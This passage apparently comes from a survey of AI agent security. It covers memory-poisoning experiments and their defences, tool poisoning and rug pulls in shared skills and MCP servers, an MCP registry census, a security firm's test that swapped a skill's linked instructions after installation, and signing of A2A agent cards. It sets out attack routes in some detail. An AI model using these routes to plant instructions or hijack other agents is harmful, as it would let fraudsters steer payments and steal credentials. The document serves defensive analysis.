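Poison that arrived through tool results or other agents' messages consistently did more damage than poison typed by a user. For the purchasing agent, that makes the supplier's agent a riskier source of memories than the manager. Email and calendar invitations are also effective routes. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested both against five memory designs and found that about 98% of the planted items entered memory and about 60% went on to change the agent's behaviour.

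Memory systems differ more in what they return to the model than in what they store. In one *MemoryDojo* experiment, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna received the attacker's text once, in a tool result during the first task. Another model had already refined the text's wording against each memory system.

| Memory system | What it returns to the model | Later tasks in which it retrieved the planted text | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attack | Runs with at least one such task |
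|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on past sessions and linked notes | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | Short facts about how people and things relate | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | A core memory that is always visible, plus search results | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | Facts plus the original sessions behind them | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Graphiti stored the planted text in every run. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the attacker's exact words, but the facts Graphiti returned left them out. The ranking also depends on the model. On Letta, the agent carried out the attack in only 5% of later tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 46% with Luna.

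### Why the rates cannot be compared

It is tempting to line these studies up and ask which attack is worst. Their success rates count different events.

| Study | What counts as success | Rate without added defences |
|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues | The agent answers with the wrong patient's data | 0% to 62% |
| Dash and colleagues | Memory contains the planted instruction, whether or not the agent ever follows it | 34% and 67% for two agents |
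| Gao and colleagues | The final answer matches the attacker's | 55% to 67% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Storage, retrieval and use all succeed on a related request | 41% to 74% for conversation, 3% to 66% for actions |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one later task in a run achieves the attacker's goal | 30% to 71% |
| Motwani | Any later request uses the planted value or carries out the planted instruction | 2% to 93% |

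Results also depend on how many chances the attacker gets. A-MEM's figures come from the same experiment, which gives 44% when counted by task and 71% when counted by run, and a longer run gives the attacker more opportunities. Some teams refined their attack text over many rounds, while Motwani used fixed templates. Useful comparisons therefore come from within one study, where only the model, the memory system or the defence changes.

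### Screening what the agent writes

The simplest defence is to check each record before saving it. Gao and colleagues tested a check for consistency with existing memories, which cut the success rate of single false records from 45% to 5%. Situation-triggered records still succeeded 28% of the time, and split records 23%. Combining write checks with source weighting at retrieval and anomaly filtering cut the overall attack success rate from 62.6% to 10.7%, and performance on clean tasks fell by less than a percentage point. The remaining attacks are hard to screen out because each record looks acceptable when it arrives.

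A language model that screens an agent's memories can reject too many or accept malicious ones. Sunil and colleagues had language models score how trustworthy each candidate memory was. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, which left the agent with no memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151 and gave all 82 a perfect score, although 54 of them were malicious.

Instructions to the model are also an unreliable defence. Pulipaka and colleagues optimised a warning against saving memories from outside documents, which cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored conversational goals to 6.2%. When the attacker could tailor the text to the warning, the rate returned to 64.6%.

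False facts are a particular problem for any screen that looks for commands. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors, and the best caught 84% of attacks with obvious signals but 42.5% of those phrased as ordinary information. Torres and colleagues propose AM-Sentry, which screens memories both before saving and at retrieval. Its middle setting gives each candidate a vulnerability score:

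*V* = *type* × (1 − *origin*)

An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from an untrusted email has a *V* of 0.8. The system rejects it, as it does anything at 0.6 or above. But contact information has a type score of 0.1, so if the judge files a fraudster's new account number under that heading, *V* is 0.08, which is below the threshold. The strictest setting also checks for contradictions and potential harm, which might catch the fraudulent number. Torres and colleagues report that AM-Sentry greatly reduces attack success while preserving the agent's usefulness.

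Sharma argues that a filter that checks only content cannot guarantee safety if an attacker can always write fluent text close to the expected question. In the bank-account case, for example, an email announcing a supplier's new account can read the same whether it is honest or fraudulent, and only its origin can distinguish the two.

### Source labels

Motwani measured the benefits and drawbacks of recording that origin. Each run simulated 60 sessions of a back-office assistant that received facts from the user, genuine facts from outside documents, and planted facts. In one condition, the model saw a label on each memory marking it as trusted or untrusted. In another, the surrounding software also enforced the labels by preventing untrusted memories from starting actions and requiring the user to confirm any payment that relied on one.

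| Model | Attack success, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Every model preferred a trusted memory to an untrusted one when it had both, but the models differed when they had only the untrusted memory. Llama's remaining 5% came entirely from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten, and it rose to 15% when that user approved half.

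With enforcement on and no attacker present, the agents correctly completed 86% of requests without involving the user, a drop of 3 to 14 percentage points. The user had to confirm each legitimate change once, such as a supplier's move to a new bank. Showing labels without enforcing them caused a larger drop for some models, up to 30 points for Gemini. In that condition the system merged the user's own answers with untrusted notes, marked the result untrusted and later deleted it, so the agent had to ask again.

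Motwani used simple planted texts and did not adapt them to the defence, so the zeros are a best case for the defence. The result for labels alone is stronger evidence, because even these simple texts got past the labels on two of the six models.

### Lineage tracking

A label helps only if the agent keeps it when summarising. Suppose the agent reads the fraudster's email, a delivery report and last year's invoices, then writes a supplier profile. Because the agent wrote the profile, it can sign it with its own key. The profile then passes a signature check, even though it contains the false account number, which is now attributed to the agent.

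*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tracks the lineage of each memory, meaning the earlier entries it came from. Every entry carries a signature and a list of these parent entries, weighted by how much each one influenced it. The system also adds a hash of each entry to an append-only log, which exposes later changes to the entry. If a chain of strong links leads back to an untrusted source, the new entry inherits the untrusted label. The agent may still read it, but the software blocks payments and other sensitive actions that depend on it.

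The hard part is estimating influence. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% with each further summary. By the fifth summary it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so a system that counts only links above 0.30 as strong would lose the "untrusted" label. They recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains that long, but a lower threshold also marks more harmless memories as untrusted.

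The main test was scripted and used no live models. Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and lineage stopped all three. A second test ran six banking cases with a live model in a deliberately vulnerable setup. The attack succeeded in all six cases without lineage and in none with it. These results are good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but they provide little evidence about how well it would track influence in a busy agent's memory.

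### Separate stores and rollback

MINJA works because the agent stores one user's questions in memory and draws on them when it serves other users. Giving each user a separate store prevents this, but it also stops agents from sharing experience, so one buyer's agent would no longer learn from another buyer's trouble with late deliveries. Sunil and colleagues note that the hospital agent pools memory to share such experience. Separate stores also don't stop the fraudster's email, which goes straight into the victim's own store.

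Deleting a false record may not be enough, because agents write new notes about tasks in which they used old ones. In the *MemoryDojo* experiment with refined attacks, 37% to 63% of the tasks that retrieved planted text drew at least partly on entries that the system had created or rewritten after the original attack. Lineage lets the company remove everything that descends from the fraudster's email and keep the rest. Motwani found that this works only if the record of origin survived the agent's own note-taking.

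Without lineage, the company can restore a copy of the memory from before the attack, but it loses every genuine price and delivery note added since. Setting memories from outside sources to expire automatically limits how long a false record lasts, but it deletes genuine facts on the same schedule. No rollback recovers a payment the agent has already made.

### What the SMSR certificate guarantees

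Most of these defences are supported only by test results. Sharma's SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) also has a certificate, which is a mathematical upper limit on an attacker's chance of success under stated assumptions.

Its first part puts a message authentication code on every memory. In Sharma's tests, attackers who could write to the database but lacked the server's key had success rates of 93% to 100% without the code and zero with it. The code does not stop corrupt memories that come from a legitimate user or from an email the agent saves, because the system gives those records valid codes too.

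The second part limits the influence of any few records:

1. The system retrieves the *m* most relevant memories, for example 20.
2. It draws *k* of them at random, for example five, and has the model answer using only those.
3. It repeats the draw *n* times, for example five.
4. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

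If *t* of the *m* memories are false, the chance that one draw contains none of them is

*p* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one false record among 20, *p* is 0.75. The proof assumes the worst, that a single false record always corrupts the answer. The attacker then needs at least three bad draws out of five:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

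The attack's success rate is therefore limited to 10.4%, and in 450 trials it was 8.0%. But a fraudster who can send one email can usually send three, and with three false records among the 20, the limit rises to 68.4%, which offers little protection. Keeping the limit below 10% against three false records would take a pool of 57 memories.

The certificate also holds only if the key stays secret, every write passes through the signing step, and the judge labels answers reliably. If the judge mistakes a malicious answer for a correct one, the system may return it. A smaller gap is that the proof counts outright majorities, but with three possible labels the vote can split two, two and one. In that case, the limit holds only if the system breaks the tie against the malicious answer.

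SMSR makes ten model calls per question instead of one, and correct answers to harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%. A-MemGuard, a rival method without a certificate, did about as well in the same test, with 3.8% attack success. Unlike A-MemGuard, SMSR gives a known limit on attack success while the number of false records stays small. A purchasing agent using SMSR would also have to vote on proposed payments before making any, because it cannot pay the same invoice five times to find the most common result.

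### Does better memory mean a larger attack surface?

Dash and colleagues argue that saving freely and recalling automatically make an agent's memory useful but also make the agent easier to poison. They compared two agents running on the same model: HERMES, which saves more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, and OpenClaw, which reads memory only when it initiates a search. HERMES stored 67% of planted items and OpenClaw 34%. For the five kinds of attack that apply to both agents, the combined rate of storage and later influence was roughly 44% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

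That is a large gap, but the two agents differ in several ways, and the study did not measure how useful either memory was. In *MemoryDojo*, which did measure usefulness, each system went through about 50 harmless conversations and a poisoned run of tasks, then answered a question about the earlier conversations. A-MEM and Memora answered best, at 77% and 75%, and were also the two most exposed to the attack. Graphiti, however, was both more accurate than Mem0 (70% against 64%) and less exposed, with the attack reaching 13% of its runs against 22% of Mem0's. The test used only 31 conversation histories, so the accuracy gap between Graphiti and Mem0 amounts to about two questions.

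Motwani gives stronger evidence that a memory's usefulness and its exposure to attack are not necessarily linked. Without defences or attackers, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all completed essentially every request from memory, so their memories were equally useful, at least on this workload. Under attack, their failure rates were 93%, 43% and 23%, mainly because Llama saved everything it read. Too much caution also causes failures. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents, and 5% of its requests then failed because a detail was missing.

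An agent that never saves anything from outside cannot suffer this kind of poisoning, so a useful memory always brings some exposure. The rest of the exposure depends on whether the system records where each memory came from and whether it lets the agent move money based on an unconfirmed one.

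## Can users trust agents, skills and tools that others have shared?

A listing in a public registry, thousands of installations and a clean security scan are weak evidence that a shared component is safe. Its author may have hidden harmful instructions in it from the start, or may change it after users have checked it. The company with the purchasing agent installed the stranger's skill on purpose, so the agent will treat the skill's text as instructions. An attacker who controls that text doesn't need to disguise it as a memory or a quote.

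### What people share

People mainly share model weights, whole agents, skills and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through MCP.

| Component | How it can be harmful at release | How it can change later |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training has left a backdoor, or the file format allows code to run when someone opens the file | The publisher replaces the files under the same name |
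| Whole agent | The package contains harmful code or standing instructions | The owner of a hosted agent gives it new instructions, tools or a different model |
| Skill | Its instructions or scripts are harmful | The author releases a new version, or edits a web page that the skill sends the agent to |
| MCP server | Its code is harmful, or a tool's description contains hidden instructions | The author releases a new version, or changes a server that runs on the author's own machines |

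A local MCP server runs on the user's computer and can access whatever the user's account can access, unless something restricts it. A remote server runs on its owner's machines, so the user has no copy to inspect and the owner can change it at any time.

The agent's software puts a plain-language description of each MCP tool in the model's input so that the model can decide when to use the tool. Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in that description. For example, the description of a price-comparison tool might contain an instruction for the purchasing agent to read a file of supplier passwords and include it with each query. The instructions can take effect even if the agent never calls the tool, because they are already in the model's input.

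In a rug pull, a component that users trust later becomes malicious. The author may have planned this from the start, or an attacker may have taken over the author's account and released a harmful update.

Some components are already malicious when users download them. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent, and confirmed through human review that 76 (1.9%) contained malicious instructions. Snyk also reported at least one security issue in 36.8% of the skills. The 1.9% figure is the better guide to deliberate attacks, since a security issue can be an honest mistake.

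### A census of MCP servers

Demonstrations of tool poisoning and rug pulls show that the attacks work, but not how often users encounter them. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) set out to count weaknesses across MCP's entire public registry. The census, published in September 2026, covers all 21,643 servers listed at a single point in August, with 72,606 records of their successive versions. Kraishan obtained source code for about two-thirds of the servers (14,353).

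A scanner then searched the code for 31 patterns in eight classes of weakness. Pattern matching is quick but crude, and can, for example, find a line that runs a command without establishing whether an outsider's text could reach it. Kraishan therefore checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, 42 from each of the seven classes that had any. Of these, 165 were real, so the scanner's precision (the share of its findings that are correct) was 56%. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two contained a real problem.

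Precision varied so much between classes that Kraishan corrected each one separately.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts network connections without proper access control | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Loads other people's code without fixing the version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
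| Forwards a user's credentials to another service | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Handles passwords or keys carelessly | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Takes broader authority than it needs | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Lets outside text become a command | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | – | – |

For the most common weakness, the correction is:

9.57% × 0.71 ≈ 6.8%

The scanner flagged 1,373 servers. Kraishan checked 42 findings in this class and 30 were real, so about 980 of those servers probably have the weakness. The same correction cuts the share of servers that let outside text become a command to a sixth of the scanner's figure, so studies that publish raw scanner output can be badly misleading. Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have at least one high-severity weakness, compared with the 11.1% the scanner flagged.

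These estimates are rough. With only 42 checks per class, the estimate for open network access ranges from 5.4% to 7.9%, and one person made all the judgements. The correction removes false alarms but does not account for problems the scanner missed. Kraishan also did not run any servers or try to break into them, and a server that accepts connections from any machine may sit behind a firewall that blocks them.

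Kraishan blames most of the open access on careless default settings in the templates developers start from. If templates accepted connections only from the same computer by default, new servers would be protected without anyone having to find an attacker.

### The absence of overt tool poisoning

The scanner found no tool poisoning. It looked for tool descriptions with instructions to override earlier instructions, hide the model's actions from the user or read credential files before doing anything else. Kraishan calculates from the 14,353 servers that at most 0.027% are likely to contain poisoning this obvious.

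That limit is probably too low, because the scanner extracted tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories and could not check the rest for poisoning. Applying the same formula to those 4,238 repositories gives a limit of about 0.09%. Obvious poisoning still appears to be rare in the registry, although security researchers discuss it more than any other attack on MCP.

Disguised poisoning could be more common. The scanner would miss instructions in unusual wording, and it read at most 40 files from each repository. It also read published source code, whereas an agent receives tool descriptions from the running server. The owner of a remote server could publish clean code and send agents different descriptions. The census gives no estimate for the third of servers without available code.

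### Servers that change under the same name

Kraishan compared consecutive versions of the about 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Just over half (51.1%) had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed.

The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any edit to a description as a silent change. Of the servers with silent changes, 3,242, or about nine in ten, had changes to their descriptions, and many of these may have been corrections or clearer wording.

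More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name in the registry but moved their remote address to a different host. If the purchasing agent used one of these servers to look up orders, its queries would start going to another machine, and MCP would not notify the company. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, such as a change of hosting provider, but neither the registry nor the agent's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

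The registry's 72,606 version records also contain no tool definitions, so a server's owner can change what a tool does without leaving a trace in the registry. The census could therefore overstate the number of worrying changes by counting edited descriptions, and still miss actual rug pulls.

Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so if 5% of the stable servers had such a finding, about 13.5% of the servers with silent changes would have one. The link is only a correlation. Kraishan favors the explanation that hurried or inexperienced developers both change their servers often and leave weaknesses in them. The comparison also did not account for the amount of code, although larger servers had more findings and may well change more often. A silent change is a reason to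 look at a server more closely, but preventing the change would not remove the server's weaknesses.

Popularity was a poor guide. Across all scanned servers, the number of stars (public bookmarks on GitHub) had almost no correlation with the number of findings. When Kraishan compared servers of similar size and age, the odds of a high-severity finding were roughly a fifth as high for those with 1,000 stars as for those with none. But popular servers also tend to be larger, which raises the risk, and users choosing between real servers cannot hold size equal.

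### Scanners that disagree

Registries often scan skills before listing them. ClawHub uses three scanners, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares the scanners' results on 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. The study comes from the OpenClaw Foundation, which is behind the registry, and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of web addresses. A static analyser looks for risky patterns in text and code, such as exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model and fixed rules to judge whether a skill's instructions and the authority it requests could be dangerous. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry. For 81.9% of those, only one scanner raised a flag. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry.

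Much of the disagreement comes from SkillSpector, which flagged 48.7% of all skills and accounts for 91% of those that only one scanner flagged. The other two scanners, VirusTotal and the static analyser, also rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586, or 6.5%.

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. The registry's own review system, which combines the scanner results with other information, gave each skill a final verdict:

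| Final verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

A registry that relied on SkillSpector alone would have missed 192 of the 206 skills judged malicious, and one that relied on VirusTotal alone would have passed most of those judged suspicious. These included a skill for controlling a Roku television device, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill did what it promised, but it also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram without clearly disclosing this or controlling who could send them.

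The table cannot show which scanner is most accurate, because a language model, not a person, produced the final verdicts after seeing the scanners' results. The "malicious" verdict also covers more than attacks on the user. For example, one skill received it for openly helping agents evade websites' bot detection.

SkillSpector raised tool-poisoning warnings on 5,084 skills, but the registry judged 1,621 of those clean. Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning among MCP servers. The two studies examined different components with different detectors, which may explain the gap, and neither count is necessarily a reliable measure of real attacks.

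### How a harmless skill became a test attack

A scanner can also be right about everything it reads and still miss the attack. In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a test by the security firm AIR, which published a skill for designing web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. The test went as follows:

1. AIR offered the skill to a popular collection on GitHub with around 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the skill appeared under the collection's star count.
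2. The skill directed agents to install additional Stitch software by following instructions on an outside web page. AIR owned the page's domain, but the link at first led to Google's genuine documentation.
3. AIR ran the skill through several scanners, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, and all of them marked it safe. It then promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement.
4. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page. The new instructions had the agent download and run a script, which sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

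A real attacker could have used the script to access anything the agent could. AIR says about 26,000 agents followed the changed instructions, some on corporate accounts. That number is the firm's own, and AIR was preparing to sell a managed skill marketplace when it published the result. By September it had launched with $50 million to sell what it calls a firewall for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026).

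The marketplace's own counter partly supports this, showing 27,500 installations in an undated listing, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026). But an installation does not mean that an agent ran the skill after AIR changed the page, and the count may include later installations.

Timing was only part of the failure, because one scanner also misidentified a domain's owner. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), dated 23 April, noted that the skill fetched instructions from outside. It described the address as the vendor's own domain and the step as a standard setup procedure, but the domain had no connection with Google. A reviewer who checked who owned it could have caught the problem before AIR changed anything.

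Checking who owns a linked page would not help if an attacker later took over a genuine vendor's page. The only complete remedy for linked pages that can change is to include the instructions in the skill itself or to prevent the agent from following pages that nobody has reviewed.

Evidence besides AIR's figures also shows the weakness of one-time scanning. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had slipped skills past ClawHub's detector and several other scanners, according to The Hacker News. Trail of Bits pointed out that an attacker can keep adjusting a package until it passes, while the scanner has to classify whatever version it receives.

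### Model signing and build provenance

Model signing protects a model's weight files with the same kind of signed manifest used for training sets. Anyone who downloads the model can check the files against the publisher's manifest.

Checking a model's signature can reveal that someone swapped the weights on a download site, but not that the model already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it. The user must also know whose key to expect, because an impostor can publish a model under a nearly identical name and sign it with their own valid key. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so whoever adapts a model needs to sign the result and record which base model they used.

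Publishers can sign skills and other packages in the same way, although ClawHub had only proposed signing when Koc and colleagues studied it. (A signature on an A2A agent card covers only the card, not the behaviour of the agent it describes.)

Developers publish source code, but users often install a package built from it. An engineer at the purchasing company could review the source of an order-lookup server and then install a package containing something else. Build provenance addresses this problem by having the service that builds the package sign a statement of the exact source version, the build process and the package's hash.

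If an attacker steals a maintainer's upload password and publishes a package built on a laptop, they cannot produce a valid provenance statement from the usual build service, so software that requires one will reject the package. If the attacker instead adds harmful code to the source, the build service will build it and sign an accurate statement. Investigators can still use provenance afterwards to find the change and every package that contains it.

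Neither method works for a remote MCP server, because the user never receives the program that runs there. For servers that users do install, Kraishan found that signing and build provenance were largely absent from the MCP ecosystem.

### Version pinning

Pinning means recording the exact version of a component, ideally with its hash, and refusing to load anything else. If the stranger releases a new version of the skill with harmful instructions, the purchasing agent keeps using the old one until someone at the company approves the update. Pinning is therefore the most direct defence against a rug pull that arrives as an update.

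Pinning would not have stopped AIR, because the skill stayed the same while the page it linked to changed, so every hash check would have passed. Pinning also preserves any flaws in the first version, and it delays security fixes as well as attacks. Someone has to review updates promptly, or the company will run old code with known weaknesses.

For remote servers, Kraishan recommends that the agent's software record the host on first use and alert the user if it changes. This would have revealed all 370 moves in the census to anyone who had already connected. The software can also hash the tool descriptions and compare the hashes at each connection. But neither check would detect a server's owner changing only what the tool does with the data.

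### Permission manifests

A permission manifest lists what a component may do, such as which files it may read and which network addresses it may contact. The platform blocks everything else. The manifest for the purchasing agent's skill might let it read the catalogue and past prices, but not run downloaded programs or open the payment system.

This limits the damage even when nobody has recognised the component as harmful. A manifest that prohibited downloaded scripts would have stopped AIR's test if the platform had applied it to everything the agent did while following the skill. If the platform had restricted only the scripts packaged with the skill, the agent could still have used its own broader permissions to download the new one.

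Manifests cannot prevent harm that uses only permitted actions. A skill that compares quotes has to read them, and it could rank a favoured supplier first without accessing any forbidden files. Authors also have a reason to request broad permissions, because a skill that lacks one it needs will fail for some users. SkillSpector flagged excess authority in 9,641 ClawHub skills, more than any other concern. The registry judged nearly half of those skills clean, so a skill that isn't malicious may still request more access than a cautious company wants to grant.

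### Renewed consent after changes

Renewed consent means that the platform asks the user to approve a component again after it changes in an important way. Kraishan wants platforms to ask again when a component moves to a new host, and wants registries to publish comparisons of successive versions so that the agent's software can show the user what has changed.

Deciding which changes matter is difficult. Among the servers in the census that changed, the median gap between changed versions was one day. A user who had to approve every edit would soon stop reading the requests. Only 441 of the 16,627 changes that Kraishan recorded, or about one in 38, were moves to a new host. If users were asked only about those moves and about new permissions or tools, they would get fewer requests and have more reason to read each one. An attacker could still make a harmful change of another kind without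 triggering a request.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has rules for the first approval. Its *Security Best Practices* requires software that installs local servers with one click to display the complete command it will run, warn that the command executes code, and wait for explicit approval. The project's earlier proposal on these installations warned that people become comfortable running anything labelled as an MCP server. Displaying the command helps an engineer who can read it, but a purchasing manager may be unable to tell a normal command from a malicious one.

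### The dispute over MCP's software kits

In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that one of the biggest risks lay in the official software kits that developers use to add MCP to their products. An application starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with the server over standard input and output (stdio). The kits run whatever command the configuration contains, even if it does not start an MCP server.

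OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in Anthropic's design. OX reports running its own commands on six live commercial platforms and lists ten publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities, three of them patched at the time. It also placed a harmless test version of a malicious server in nine of the 11 registries it tried. OX wants the kits to restrict which commands can run, because a single change there would protect every product built on them.

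Anthropic declined to change the design. In a reply quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical article whose author offers a rival security tool, the company said that running a command is an explicit part of how these servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". OX says Anthropic considers developers responsible for checking any outside input that reaches the command. LangChain, which makes a widely used kit for building agents, gave OX much the same answer, and the makers of FastMCP said that stdio starts a program by design.

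According to the Model Context Protocol's own *Security Policy*, a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", and the stdio channel "is not a sandbox". On this view, running a command does not breach a security barrier, because the kits never promised one.

That reasoning is sound when the computer's owner chooses the command, but it is less convincing for many of OX's cases, in which someone else could choose it. Several products let visitors to a web page enter the settings for a new MCP server, then ran the visitor's command on the product's own machine. In the coding tool Windsurf, a prompt injection could run a command without the user clicking anything. OX named four other coding tools as vulnerable, including Anthropic's Claude Code, but said that attacks on them required some action by the user.

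The products' developers made the mistake of letting outsiders supply a command. The dispute is over whether a widely used kit should also guard against such a common mistake. OX's strongest evidence is Flowise, a product that did filter commands, permitting only certain programs and removing special characters. OX bypassed the filter in one step, using an option of a permitted program to launch something else.

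But the Flowise case also weakens one of OX's proposed remedies. OX asked Anthropic to add a list of permitted commands to the kits, but a list that checks only the program's name would fail in the same way. OX's proposal that applications start servers only from a fixed manifest is stronger, because outsiders could not supply command text. It would restrict developers who legitimately need to start servers with settings chosen at run time, and OX suggested that they switch on a clearly marked dangerous mode.

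OX's totals are less convincing than its examples. It cites more than 150 million downloads, but one developer can download a kit many times, and a product is exposed only if untrusted text can reach the command. Its figure of "up to 200,000" vulnerable installations is an estimate. According to flyingpenguin, OX confirmed 7,374 public servers as vulnerable.

After OX Security's first report, Anthropic added a warning to its security documentation to use stdio adapters with caution, but OX considers the underlying problem unfixed. Both OX and Model Context Protocol recommend running local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network, to limit the damage a harmful command can do.

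## How does an agent know which agent it is dealing with?

An agent can check that whoever answers it controls a particular web domain or private key, but this does not establish that the domain or key belongs to the company the agent meant to reach. The people running the agent have to confirm that some other way, for example by exchanging keys with a supplier when they sign a contract. Today's agent protocols have good tools for the cryptographic check, though many are optional, but they offer little help in identifying a key's owner.

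### An A2A exchange from start to finish

Suppose the purchasing agent wants a quote for 40 chairs. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The purchasing agent, acting as the client, fetches the supplier's agent card. The card normally sits at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain, but the client can also take it from a catalogue or from its own settings.
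2. The card lists the supplier agent's addresses in order of preference, each with the message format it accepts. The client picks the first one it can use.
3. The client connects over TLS, and the supplier's server presents its certificate. The client then logs in by a method named in the card, such as an API key (a long password for programs), an OAuth token (a temporary pass from a login service) or mutual TLS. Its company has to obtain these credentials beforehand, outside A2A.
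4. The client sends a message asking for the quote, and the supplier's agent opens a task with its own ID.
5. The client follows the task until it finishes and collects the quote as an "artifact", A2A's term for a finished piece of output.

If the client cannot use any of the listed addresses, it should stop rather than guess, according to an August 2026 guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the A2A project.

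The two sides identify themselves differently. The supplier has a domain, a certificate and perhaps a signed card. The purchasing agent needs no card, so the supplier identifies it only by its credentials. If an employee leaks the API key, anyone who finds it can request quotes in the company's name. The messages don't identify the sender either, because their "role" field only distinguishes the client from the server.

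### Lookalikes, copied cards and invented skills

An impostor can impersonate a supplier without breaking TLS by registering a domain that looks like the supplier's, obtaining a genuine certificate for it, and publishing a card there under the supplier's name. The purchasing agent then has an encrypted connection to the wrong company. The A2A protocol does not stop two agents from using the same name.

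*A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. The copy is hard to spot because its name, description and login methods match the original. A client that uses it sends its work, and possibly its credentials, to the attacker.

The card also lists the agent's "skills", which here are descriptions of what it can do, not packages to install. The agent's owner writes them, and A2A has no way of testing them. A dealer that has never sold furniture can list "binding quotes for office furniture" and receive requests. The client's model may also read these descriptions when it chooses an agent, so an attacker can put a prompt injection in them. Ghumare advises developers to treat the whole card as untrusted input.

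### Signing the supplier's card

A2A cards have had a place for signatures since version 0.3 in July 2025, according to Ghumare, and version 1.0 specified how to make and check them. The main complication is that two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order, which produces different hashes. The supplier and the client therefore both convert the card to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, before the supplier signs it and the client verifies it.

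Here is the quote agent's card in canonical form, shortened to three fields and without the "https" prefix on the address:

```
{"name":"Chair Quotes","supportedInterfaces":[{"protocolBinding":"JSONRPC","protocolVersion":"1.0","url":"quotes.supplier.example/a2a"}],"version":"1.0.0"}
```

The fields are in alphabetical order, and the unnecessary spaces are gone. A2A also has rules for which empty fields to leave out. Call this text *c*. The rest of the procedure is:

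1. The supplier writes a short header *h*. It names the signing algorithm and the key, and can include an address from which clients can download the public key.
2. The supplier encodes both texts in a plain alphabet (the function *B* below), joins them with a full stop and signs the result with its private key: *s* = Sign(*sk*, *B*(*h*) ‖ "." ‖ *B*(*c*)).
3. It adds *h* and *s* to the card's signatures field and publishes the card.
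4. The client downloads the card, sets the signatures field aside and rebuilds *c* from what remains.
5. The client fetches the public key *pk*, or finds it in its own store, and runs Verify(*pk*, *B*(*h*) ‖ "." ‖ *B*(*c*), *s*).

Verification succeeds if nobody has changed the card. If an attacker changes "supplier" in the address to "supp1ier", with a digit one in place of the letter l, the client rebuilds a different text *c*′, and the old signature does not match it. In AG2, a framework for building agents, the connection then fails before the client sends any request, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

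The attacker could instead delete the signature and hope that the client accepts an unsigned card. AG2 prevents this by requiring a signature once a developer turns verification on. Checking signatures only when they are present would give a client almost no protection.

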